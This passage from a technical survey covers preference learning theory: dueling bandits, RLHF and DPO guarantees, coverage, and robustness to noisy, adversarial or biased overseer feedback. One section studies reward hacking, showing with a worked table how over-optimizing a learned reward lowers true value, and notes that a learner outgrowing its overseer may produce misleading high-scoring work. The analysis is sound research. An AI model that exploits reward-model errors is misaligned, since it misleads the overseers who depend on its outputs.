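As Richtárik and Mahran point out, Jamieson and colleagues' proof of their lower bound allows comparisons only within a bounded region. The bound therefore doesn't directly rule out faster learning from options outside that region, but it does apply to an overseer who looks only at small changes near the optimum, where choices are least informative.

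### Utilities that change from round to round

The director's priorities may shift while the learner is still adjusting. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, August 2026) lets the utility function change arbitrarily every round, provided the changes don't depend on the learner's choices. It measures pair regret, which compares both options shown with the best fixed settings.

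The method turns each choice into a rough estimate of the slope and passes it to an ordinary optimization algorithm. Showing options at a distance δ from the current settings adds at most about δ to the regret each round, or δT over T rounds. A smaller δ makes the slope estimates noisier, and this noise adds about √T/δ. The two terms are equal when δ is T^(−1/4), which makes the total regret of order T^(3/4).

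| Assumptions about utility | Regret | Rounds needed to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | T^(3/4) | 16 times as many |
| Also strongly concave, or smooth | T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |
| Also strongly concave and smooth | √T | 4 times as many |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors, and "smooth" means the slope never changes abruptly. *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) had already reached the last rate in the table for a fixed utility function, so the advance is that the rate also holds when the function changes.

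All of these bounds require a link function whose slope at zero is known and nonzero, so they don't cover an overseer with p above 1. Chen and colleagues also proved that this slope can't be inferred from choices alone.

### Without concavity

Few real problems have only one peak. If the settings are the weights of a neural network, utility is not a concave function of them, and finding the best point of an arbitrary function is NP-hard in the worst case, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. The theory therefore guarantees only a stationary point, where the slope of utility is close to zero in every direction. This point might be the highest peak, a lower one, or a saddle between two peaks.

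In *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (June 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues proved that with exact choices a learner can visit a point with slope at most ε after about d²/ε^1.5 comparisons, where d is the number of settings. Their algorithm estimates the curvature of the utility function as well as the uphill direction. Each step from a point that isn't stationary raises utility by at least about ε^1.5, and utility is bounded, so the number of such steps is limited. The comparison count improves on the best earlier rate, d/ε², only when ε is below about 1/d², or 0.0001 for 100 settings.

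The learner visits such a point but can't tell which of the visited points it was, because exact choices never show how steep the slope is. Wang and colleagues suggest returning the visited point with the highest utility, though that point may not be stationary.

They left the Bradley–Terry case open. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) had shown that a simple algorithm with noisy choices converges to a stationary point under standard assumptions. Chen and colleagues now show that on the order of d²/ε⁶ comparisons are enough, or d²/ε⁵ if curvature changes gradually, so halving ε takes 64 or 32 times as many comparisons. Their ε limits how fast any small change can raise the chance of winning, and the learner can estimate that chance from the overseer's choices.

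That chance depends on both the true slope and the overseer's sensitivity. If the director can barely tell similar reports apart, almost every report meets the condition, even those that could be much better, so a learner writing the same reports would pass the test sooner under a less sensitive overseer.

Even a perfectly reliable overseer can leave the learner at a local optimum below the best one if it approves only small steps. Suppose the bank's system writes a two-page summary worth 0.6, while a full risk analysis would be worth 0.9. Adding a few unfinished pieces of analysis to the summary lowers its worth to 0.4. The director correctly rejects every small step towards the full analysis, because each one makes the report worse. The learner stays 0.3 below the best report, and more comparisons of the same kind won't help. In coactive learning, this gap would count as slack, since no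 small correction closes any part of it.

The director may well prefer the full analysis to the summary if shown both, but a learner that tries only small changes will never write the full analysis for the director to compare.

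## Training language models on comparison data

Pretraining gives a language model some chance of writing almost any kind of report, so it doesn't have to reach a full risk analysis by small changes. Developers use comparisons to shift those chances, and the guarantees depend heavily on how large the chances were initially.

### A reward model and a penalty

In the first stage of RLHF, developers fit the reward model r(x, y) by maximum likelihood, which means picking the function that makes the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, they look for the policy π that maximizes

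(average of r over π's answers) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. The KL divergence, KL(π, π₀), is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and large if π often gives answers that π₀ rarely would. The coefficient β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π₀.

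The best policy has a simple formula:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

To see why, call this policy π*. Substituting its formula turns the objective into a constant minus β × KL(π, π*), which is highest when π = π*.

Suppose the reference model writes a plain summary 90% of the time and a risk analysis 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the analysis 2 points higher. With β = 1, training raises the odds of an analysis from 1:9 to 7.4:9, a probability of 45%. With β = 0.5, the odds rise to 54.6:9, a probability of 86%. Training multiplies existing odds, which helps explain why, as Lambert notes, RLHF needs a strong starting point.

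DPO solves the same formula for r, which gives β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a request and so cancels out in comparisons. Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fit the policy directly.

### What a fixed set of comparisons can guarantee

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed training on n comparisons collected in advance. They assumed that utility is a weighted sum of d known features. The error in the maximum-likelihood weights shrinks at the rate √(d/n), but only in directions that the data cover.

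A policy that maximizes the estimated reward can fail however much data there is. Suppose report A is worth 1 and reports B and C are worth 0. The director compares A with B thousands of times, but compares A with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate places C as far above A as the model allows, so the learner picks C, which is worth 1 less than A. The expected loss is 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B won't reduce it. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four options in which the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above 1.

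A pessimistic learner avoids this by giving each report the lowest value that fits the data reasonably well. C could be 2.9 points worse than A and still win a single comparison 5% of the time. Relative to A, the pessimistic value of C is therefore about −2.9 and A's is 0, so the learner picks A. In the four-option case, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The general guarantee for the pessimistic learner is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

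shortfall ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × coverage term

if the comparisons cover every direction that matters. As in the dueling bandit bounds, κ grows exponentially with the range of utilities because of saturation. The coverage term measures how uncertain the data leave the value of the best policy. If every comparison is between A and one of its rivals, and the best report is the rival in a share q of them, the term is 1/√q. Multiplying it by 1/√n gives 1/√(nq), and nq is the number of comparisons that include the best report. A million comparisons are therefore worth no more than one if the best report appears in only one of them.

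Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this dependence on coverage, d and n by more than a constant factor. They also point out that the guarantee holds when the learner is compared with any other policy instead of the best one, using that policy's coverage. The pessimistic learner will therefore do about as well as the best policy that the data cover well, but may miss a much better one that they cover poorly. In the example, it would still pick A even if C were excellent.

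Exact pessimism is impractical for a neural network because the learner would have to search through all plausible reward functions. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near answers that resemble those in the data.

### Why greedy sampling is enough under the penalty

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model improves. Earlier theory for this case used exploration bonuses, which make the learner try answers whose value is uncertain. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that the learner can do without them. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

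1. It draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference model.
2. It records which answer the overseer prefers.
3. It refits the reward model to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. It puts the new estimate into the formula for π, as if the estimate were exactly right.

Total regret grows only as log T, compared with √T in the usual theory without a penalty. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Earlier algorithms reached these rates for the Bradley–Terry model using bonuses or pessimism. Wu and colleagues showed that neither is necessary, and proved the same rates for preferences that no single score can represent.

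Bonuses are unnecessary partly because the penalty prevents the learner from abandoning an answer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula can't change any answer's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that the reference model gives 10% of the time keeps a probability of at least 3.7%, even if the reward model scores it far too low. The answer keeps appearing in comparisons, so the learner can correct its mistake.

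The penalty also limits the loss from small errors in the reward model. A small error shifts the policy's probabilities only slightly, whereas without the penalty even a tiny error can switch the policy from the best answer to another. The loss in the penalized objective is at most 1/β times the average squared error. After t comparisons the error is roughly 1/√t, so the loss is roughly 1/t. Summing 1/t from 1 to T gives a total loss of about log T.

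Both effects weaken quickly as β falls. For a fixed dataset and the Bradley–Terry model, the required number of comparisons contains the factor (6/β) × e^(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1 and 79 billion at β = 0.1. In simulations with six possible answers and β = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the methods with bonuses, but its regret grew at about the same rate.

### What the penalized benchmark hides

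Regret in these results is the shortfall from the best *penalized* policy, which may rarely give the best answer. Suppose the reference model has a 10⁻⁶ probability of giving an excellent answer that scores 5 points higher than the others, which all score the same. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies that probability by e⁵, or about 148, to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. A learner with zero regret would therefore give the excellent answer about once in 6,700 attempts. Always giving it would add 5 points of reward but incur a penalty of log(10⁶), or about 13.8.

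Developers could lower β to about 0.36, at which point the optimal policy gives the excellent answer half the time. But the factor in Wu and colleagues' regret bound is then about a million, which is also roughly how many answers the reference model would have to write to produce the excellent one once. The penalty removes the need for exploration by holding the policy to a much lower standard, and that need returns when the target is an answer that the reference model hardly ever gives.

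Exploration therefore still matters for a learner that should find rare answers. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) proposed an algorithm called DEPO. They measured its regret in win rates, against the best policy without a penalty. DEPO describes each pair of answers by the difference between their features, taken from the language model's internal activations. It adds a bonus to the DPO objective that is larger for pairs that differ in ways past comparisons have rarely tested.

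The regret bound for DEPO is of order d√T, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with the range of utilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their second bound, which has a leading term of order √(dT/γ) and applies when comparisons vary by at least γ in every direction, can be tighter. It improves on the first by at most constant and logarithmic factors, because they also assume that each difference in features has length at most 1. Under that assumption γ can't exceed 1/d, so √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

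DEPO's gains were modest on general tasks and larger on some programming tasks. After three rounds of training with a reward model as the overseer, an 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate on held-out prompts of 74.1% with DEPO, 73.2% with the exploration method of Chen, Chen and colleagues, and 72.5% with repeated DPO. When a program's score on automatic tests decided each comparison, a DEPO-trained model solved 62.5% of easy programming problems, compared with 58.4% for the best alternative. On hard problems, the figures were 9.7% and 9.4%.

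### Choosing among candidates without knowing the reward

Another way to find a rare good answer is to draw many candidates from the reference model and choose one. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (August 2026) determined under what conditions a learner can choose well. In their setting, every answer is either acceptable or not, and the reference model has at least some minimum chance of writing an acceptable one. The learner trains on requests that each come with k correctly labeled candidates, then has to pick an acceptable candidate for each new request.

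Whether this is possible depends on the alignment dimension of the set of utility functions that might be true. Consider a list of answer pairs, where both answers in a pair respond to the same request. The set *shatters* the list if, for every way of labeling one answer in each pair acceptable and the other unacceptable, some function in the set agrees with all the labels. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest list that the set shatters. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a finite amount of data and a finite number of candidates are enough if and only if this dimension is finite. If it is infinite, there is always a list long enough that the learner can infer nothing about unseen pairs from the labels it has seen.

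The proof that a finite dimension is enough uses a comparator trained to pick the acceptable answer from any pair containing one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. For other pairs, it can pick either answer. Given a new request, the learner compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose 5 of 53 candidates are acceptable. If the comparator is right about every mixed pair, each acceptable candidate wins at least 48 times and each unacceptable one at most 47 times.

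The learner can sometimes choose well even when it can't learn the utility function. Suppose the reference model writes either a short or a long report for each loan request. The short one is always acceptable, while the long ones are acceptable in no particular pattern. The learner can't predict from any amount of data which new long reports are acceptable, but it can pick the short report whenever the candidates include one. If they don't, the long one must be acceptable, provided that at least one candidate is. A learner that fits a reward function first may rate both reports acceptable and then pick a long one that isn't.

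A pessimistic learner can also fail. If the two reports swap roles on one unknown request, the learner can't be certain of either report when it faces a new request, so it rejects both. The tournament still works because the alignment dimension is only 1.

The number of candidates the theorem requires depends on how often the reference model writes an acceptable answer. If it does so at least 10% of the time, the theorem requires 53 candidates for the learner to be right 99% of the time. If it does so one time in a million, the theorem requires 5.3 million. The bound on the number of training requests grows with the square of the number of candidates.

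An overseer also has to label every candidate correctly as acceptable or not, which is a stronger requirement than choosing the better of two. Hanneke and colleagues left utilities with more than two values and feedback from ordinary comparisons to future work. Their guarantee also requires only acceptable answers, so a learner that always returned a passable loan report would satisfy it, even if an outstanding report was among the candidates.

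### Outputs that no one has compared

Coverage is hard to achieve for a learner that is meant to surpass its data. Suppose the director has compared thousands of reports from an older model, which differ in arithmetic and layout but never investigate fraud. A newer model could write reports with better arithmetic than any of these. If utility is a weighted sum of features, the old comparisons cover this improvement, because the learner can estimate the weight on arithmetic from them. But it can't estimate the weight on investigating fraud, so the coverage term is infinite for a policy that does so.

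Extrapolating along familiar features is also risky. If all the drafts were under a page and the longer ones were better, a linear reward model would score a 500-page report above everything the director had read. The coverage term would not reflect this risk, because the theorem assumes that the linear form is correct.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the extreme case in which nothing extrapolates. Each answer's utility is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each request makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant. An answer that no one has compared then has the average expected utility, whatever the comparisons of other answers show. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normal draws lies only slightly further above the average as their number grows.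 Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain over the reference model is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use. With p = 1% and no limit on K, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.5σ and a million allow at most 4.5σ. A thousand times as much data doesn't even double the ceiling. The bound holds for every training method, and a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of it.

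Real answers share features, so learners can probably do better than this model implies. But the theorem shows that a learner can surpass the answers in its data only if some pattern links the value of those answers to the value of new ones. The comparisons themselves can't establish that the pattern continues to hold.

### When optimizing the learned reward does harm

A reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers can still mislead a policy trained to maximize it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example. A reference model gives a good answer and a mediocre answer 49% of the time each, and a bad answer 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the bad answer has a superficial quality that the reward model overvalues. Over the reference model's answers, the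 learned reward has a correlation of 0.88 with true value. The formula for π gives the following results:

| Penalty strength β | Chance of the bad answer | Average learned reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Almost 0 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

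Moderate training replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, but stronger training replaces the good answer with the bad one, while the learned reward keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern in language models in 2023. True reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, then levelled off or fell.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a condition under which training can't do harm. If the correlation under the reference model is ρ, and both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 there, then

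true gain ≥ ρ × (gain in learned reward) − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

where χ² is the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over the reference model's answers. This measure rises steeply when the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. In the example above, the bound guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.06 at β = 0.03, when the actual gain is 0.12. At β = 0.005, it guarantees no gain. The gain in learned reward can't exceed √χ², so the bound is useful only if the correlation is above about 0.71.

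A KL penalty reduces the harm by keeping the policy near answers on which the reward model is accurate. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that the penalty does not correct the reward model and that some large training runs have succeeded without it. Some of these runs used fixed rules for the reward, which are less likely than a learned reward to fail on unfamiliar answers.

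Staying close to the reference model does not protect against a reward model that overrates a common answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a method that could adjust output probabilities only in a restricted way exploited such an error. True reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04, while the learned reward reached 0.87.

More comparisons allow more optimization before quality declines, with diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the overseer, whose scores also defined true utility. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of the overseer's choices, then used each smaller model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers.

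For the smallest reward model, the highest true reward achieved grew slowly with M. Growth in line with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and growth in line with log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. The slow growth persisted when random errors reversed about a third of the choices. Under the theory, the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A higher limit risks over-optimization, and a lower one wastes some of the data.

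Developers can also choose comparisons that correct the reward model's most harmful errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies which answers to label with their true reward before optimizing, when the budget for labels is limited. It cites earlier work that traced the harm to high-scoring answers that the original model rarely gives. Labeling more of the model's usual answers would do little to correct errors on these rare ones. In the example above, a few labels on the bad answer would be enough if the overseer recognised it as bad. When the learner is more capable than its overseer, its rare, high-scoring answers may include both its best and its most misleading work, and the overseer would have to tell them apart.

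## How many wrong judgments the guarantees can absorb

Every overseer makes mistakes, and their effect on the learner depends on their pattern. Random mistakes only slow the learner down, while persistent ones can permanently keep it from reaching the best output, and most real mistakes fall somewhere between the two.

### Random slips

Suppose the director sometimes clicks on the wrong report by accident. If this happens with probability ν, report A's chance of winning changes from P to

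P + (1 − 2P) × ν

as *ROPO* (2024) shows in its analysis of DPO with noisy choices. A's lead over 50% therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ν. With ν = 0.2, a 60% chance becomes 56%. As long as ν is below 1/2, the better report still wins more than half the time.

The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of that lead, so slips at rate ν multiply the number by about 1/(1 − 2ν)². This factor is 25 at ν = 0.4 and 100 at ν = 0.45. For example, if the director prefers the better report 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 65 choices to identify it with 95% confidence. If slips reverse 40% of the choices, the vote needs about 1,700. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, where the factor is only 1.2 to 2.8.

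Slips also make differences look smaller than they are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 2 wins 88% of the time. With ν = 0.2 this falls to 73%, which looks like a lead of 1. Developers can correct for this by replacing the usual DPO loss on each choice with

[(1 − ν) × (loss on the recorded choice) − ν × (loss on the reversed choice)] / (1 − 2ν)

On average, this equals the loss on the choice the director meant to make. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes that the learner knows ν, but suggests tuning it on held-out data in practice. At ν = 1/2, the choices carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

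### A limited number of arbitrary errors

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, drop the assumption that errors are random. In their model, an adversary sees both options and the overseer's choice in each comparison, and can reverse up to C choices. Because the adversary represents the worst case, a guarantee against it holds for any set of up to C errors, including errors that come from a single false belief.

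For linear utilities with d features, their algorithm has regret of order κ × (d√T + dC), where κ is again 1 divided by the smallest slope of the link function. The errors add a separate term to the regret instead of multiplying √T. An earlier algorithm for learning from scores had regret of order dC√T, and *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) later separated C from √T. Ignoring d, with a million rounds and 100 errors, C√T is 100,000 while √T + C is 1,100.

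The algorithm achieves this by giving less weight to choices it was very uncertain about beforehand. After a thousand comparisons that test arithmetic, one reversed choice hardly changes the estimated weight on arithmetic. But a reversed choice in the first comparison that tests fraud detection could mislead the learner for a long time, because there are no earlier comparisons to offset it. The algorithm caps the influence of any single choice at about √d/C, measured on the scale of its own uncertainty. All C errors together can then shift its estimates by about √d, which is no more than ordinary noise does. Because of the cap, the learner needs more comparisons in unfamiliar directions, and these add about dC to the regret.

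No algorithm can do much better. Suppose there are d kinds of report and one is far better than the rest. The adversary can reverse enough choices to make the good kind look ordinary the first C times the learner shows it. A learner that drops a kind before showing it about C times may drop the good one, so it has to show each of the d kinds about C times.

Errors do less harm if they can't depend on which options the learner shows. For scores whose underlying utilities change every round, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) reports a corruption term of order √d × C for errors fixed in advance and d × C for errors that respond to the learner's choice. A director's mistakes depend on the reports they are reading, so the larger term applies.

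The two terms of the bound are equal when C = √T. Over a million rounds, a learner can absorb 1,000 arbitrary errors, or 0.1% of all choices, without changing the order of its regret. Over 100 million rounds, it can absorb only 0.01%. If the director makes arbitrary errors in a fixed 1% of rounds, C grows in proportion to T and the bound on average regret stops shrinking, whereas random slips at the same rate would have little effect.

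Developers also rarely know C, the number of wrong judgments. Di and colleagues let them set a tolerance instead, and a tolerance of about √T doesn't change the order of the bound. If the number of errors exceeds the tolerance, the guarantee no longer holds.

Saturation greatly increases the amount each wrong judgment adds to the bound. For the Bradley–Terry model, Di and colleagues removed κ from the term that grows with √T, but it remains in the corruption term. If utilities range from −5 to 5 and d = 10, one wrong judgment adds about 1.1 million to the bound, ignoring constant factors, which is more than the learner could lose in 50,000 rounds.

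Errors also weaken the guarantee more when developers care about the worst outcomes rather than the average. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) bounds regret for a learner that optimizes the average over its worst outcomes. For the worst 5%, the bound's ordinary term is about 4.5 times as large as it is for the average over all outcomes, and its corruption term is 20 times as large.

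With a fixed dataset, the guarantees depend on the share of corrupted comparisons, ε. According to *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), the best possible guarantees in related problems leave an error proportional to ε, while work on RLHF with weaker coverage gets an error proportional to √ε. At ε = 1%, these error terms are 0.01 and 0.1 before constants, and more data with the same share of corrupted comparisons wouldn't reduce either.

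### More raters

A bank might try to correct the director's errors by asking the whole credit committee. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies M raters who each judge every pair. Each rater's probability of preferring an option may differ from the ideal probability by at most ω in total over T rounds. The paper's algorithm has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, and no algorithm can improve on either term by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

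If every rater is off by one percentage point in each of 10,000 rounds, ω = 100. Going from one rater to 100 averages out the noise, which cuts the first term from 100 to 10. The second term stays at 100 because the raters can all share the same bias.

Ignoring the bias can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where a learner that treats all labels as unbiased and pools them has regret of order ω√T, up to a maximum of order T. In this example the regret is 10,000, as bad as learning nothing.

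### Errors that shrink as the overseer learns

People often work out what they want while using a system, so their errors may shrink over time. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, asked whether this makes learning easier. In round t, the overseer compares the two options as if the difference in their utilities were off by some amount cₜ. This error can depend on the options and on everything that has happened so far, but its size must satisfy

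|cₜ| ≤ constant × t^(ρ−1)

for some ρ between 0 and 1. A larger ρ means that errors shrink more slowly. The total error over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ.

Cheng and colleagues proved that regret is at least of order d × max(√T, T^ρ) in the worst case, even if the learner knows ρ. This bound has the same form as the lower bounds for arbitrary corruption of the same total size, so the steady improvement doesn't seem to help. The table shows the bound's effect over a million rounds, leaving out d and constant factors.

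| ρ | Error still allowed in the last round | Regret | Rounds needed to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 4 times as many |
| 0.7 | 0.016 | 16,000 | 10 times as many |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 250,000 | 1,000 times as many |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | No number is enough |

When ρ is above 0.5, average regret ends up about as large as the errors the overseer still makes.

The proof uses two overseers whom the learner can't tell apart. Suppose the bank's system has one setting, the weight it gives to fuel prices, and a is how far that setting is above or below neutral. One possible director has utility βa − a²/2, which is highest at a = β, and the other has utility −βa − a²/2, which is highest at a = −β. If each director's errors cancel the first term, both make the same choices. Whatever setting the learner picks, it falls short of the best utility by at least β²/2, averaged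 over the two directors.

If the settings stay within β of neutral, cancelling that term requires an error of at most 2β² per comparison. An error of size c per comparison can therefore hide a shortfall of c/4 indefinitely. Errors of size T^(ρ−1) are allowed in every round, so the regret is at least about T^ρ/4 for each option shown.

With d settings, the published proof cancels the effect of each setting separately but counts only the error needed to hide one of them. Hiding all d at once can take up to d times as much error. The factor d in the lower bound is therefore less certain than its growth with T.

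Cheng and colleagues also give an algorithm, RoSMID, whose regret matches the bound up to logarithmic factors when utility is strongly concave. It adapts Kumagai's earlier method, which takes steps along slopes estimated from comparisons of nearby settings. The step size is proportional to 1/T^max(0.5, ρ), so the learner takes smaller steps when larger errors are expected. At ρ = 0.9 and a million rounds, its steps are about 250 times smaller than for a reliable overseer.

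The proof that this works has four steps:

1. An error changes the chance of each choice, which biases the slope estimate by a proportional amount.
2. The total regret is at most the regret of ordinary learning plus a term for the errors. In each round, that term is at most the bias times the distance from the best settings.
3. Strong concavity limits the distance to a multiple of the square root of the shortfall, so errors do less harm near the best settings.
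4. The bound on regret now depends on regret itself. The proof starts with a crude bound, uses it to limit the shortfalls, obtains a better bound and repeats. At ρ = 0.9 the successive bounds are T^1.5, T^1.2, T^1.05, T^0.975 and so on, approaching T^0.9.

If developers don't know ρ, they have to trade robustness against speed. With the step size suited to a reliable overseer, RoSMID's average regret still shrinks as long as the total error grows more slowly than T^(3/4). Smaller steps tolerate more error but slow learning if the overseer turns out to be reliable. For example, steps proportional to 1/T^0.7 tolerate a total error of up to about T^0.85, but regret is then at least of order T^0.7 even with a perfect overseer. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is about 16,000 instead of the 1,000 expected with the larger steps.

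The model's main assumption is that the overseer improves. Cheng and colleagues base it on behavioural studies in which people's feedback became more accurate as they interacted with a system, which is plausible for film recommendations. But if a learner outgrows its overseer, the feedback will probably become less accurate. The director can easily see what is wrong with the early loan reports, but the reports the learner asks about once it has improved have subtler faults. If the director's errors stay the same size, then ρ = 1, the bound grows in proportion to T, and the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, while if the errors grow, the model doesn't apply.

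### Errors that persist on some requests

An overseer may judge most requests reliably but get a few wrong, for instance because checking those properly takes more attention than they can spare. Suppose fraud matters in 2% of loan requests, and the director always prefers the report that leaves it out. If each omission lowers utility by 0.5, this error alone adds 0.01 to average regret, however many choices the learner collects.

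Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to quantify how hard such errors are to overcome. The feedback is biased on a fraction q of requests, and there are two possible worlds that differ only in how good the answers to those requests are. Using the wrong world's best policy costs G. Gaikwad's theorem says that after n choices the worst-case expected loss is at least about

(G/4) × e^(−8nqε²)

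where ε is the size of the bias. A second theorem says that a "calibration oracle", which flags the biased requests, lets the learner reduce the loss to η with log(G/η) / (2qε²) queries.

These formulas don't fit the problem as Gaikwad defines it. The overseer favours the truly better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in the first world and 1/2 − ε in the second. Suppose ε = 0.1, and A is better in the first world but B is better in the second. In the first world, the overseer picks A 60% of the time. In the second, it picks B 40% of the time, so it again picks A 60% of the time. Because the choices look the same in both worlds, collecting more of them can't reduce the loss. The oracle doesn't help either, because a majority vote on the flagged requests favours A in both worlds.

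The calculations do work if the overseer picks A 60% of the time in the first world and 40% in the second. But the overseer is then right 60% of the time in both, so the feedback is only noisy. The oracle's benefit is also unproven. With q = 1% and ε = 0.1, the first theorem implies that reducing the loss to a hundredth of G takes at least 4,000 queries without the oracle, while the second gives an upper bound of 23,000 with it. An oracle could still save the overseer work, since only about 230 of those 23,000 requests would be biased and need a choice.

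The surviving claim nearly restates the assumption. If the overseer's choices look the same whichever answer is right, nobody can learn the right answer from them. When the overseer is consistently mistaken, an oracle that flags requests would help only if it also revealed that the overseer is wrong more often than right on them. Otherwise, developers would need better feedback for those requests.

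### Is a slightly wrong choice model much more expensive?

No real overseer follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that even the smallest departure from the model makes learning drastically harder. Let Δ be the smallest difference in utility between any two of n outputs, and γ the largest difference between the overseer's real choice probabilities and those of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. Guo claims that the number of comparisons needed to rank the outputs jumps from order n log n / Δ² to order n²/γ² as soon as γ is above zero.

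The proof doesn't establish this. The thesis limits how much information a comparison can provide, but that limit would give a result of order n²γ²/Δ², which goes to zero as γ does. Even the n² factor comes from a counting mistake. The argument assumes that each comparison gives evidence about only one pair of neighbours in the ranking, and then requires enough evidence to settle all n − 1 pairs. In fact, one comparison can give evidence about several pairs at once.

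A second version of the proof, in the appendix, arrives at log n / (4γ²) and then equates this with n²/γ², which is about 160,000 times as large for 500 outputs. The appendix also places the jump at γ = Δ/n, not at zero.

Under the claimed rate, ranking takes fewer comparisons as γ, the allowed departure from the Bradley–Terry model, increases. That can't be right, because any preferences within 0.01 of the model are also within 0.1 of it, so allowing larger departures can't make the worst case easier.

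Guo's simulations are more interesting than the theorem. With γ = 0.01 instead of 0, the number of comparisons needed rose from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 outputs, and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500. At γ = 0.01, five times as many outputs took about 25 times as many comparisons, which fits n². A learner that dropped the Bradley–Terry model and estimated every pair's win rate separately would also need on the order of n² comparisons, because the number of pairs grows that way (500 outputs form 124,750 pairs). But that learner needs so many because it assumes no pattern across pairs, so its requirement doesn't show that a small departure from Bradley–Terry makes order n² comparisons necessary.

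### Correcting biased AI labels with human ones

Developers increasingly use language models as overseers because they are cheap, but the models' errors are often systematic. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested AI overseers for 12 biases, such as favouring answers that are longer or that appeal to authority. Most of the overseers were badly affected, including fairly strong models of the time such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

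More choices from the same AI overseer won't reveal a bias toward long reports, because the choices would look the same if long reports really were better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that telling the two apart requires either an assumption or a different kind of data. The overseer can compare two versions of a report with the same content but different presentation, so that any preference must come from the presentation. Alternatively, a few trusted labels can be used to check the assumption.

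Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use trusted labels to correct the training itself. They start with N pairs labeled by an AI and a smaller set of n pairs labeled by people, and have the AI label the second set as well. Their method, DDPO, minimizes

(average loss on the AI's N labels) − (average excess loss from using the AI's labels instead of the people's on the n pairs)

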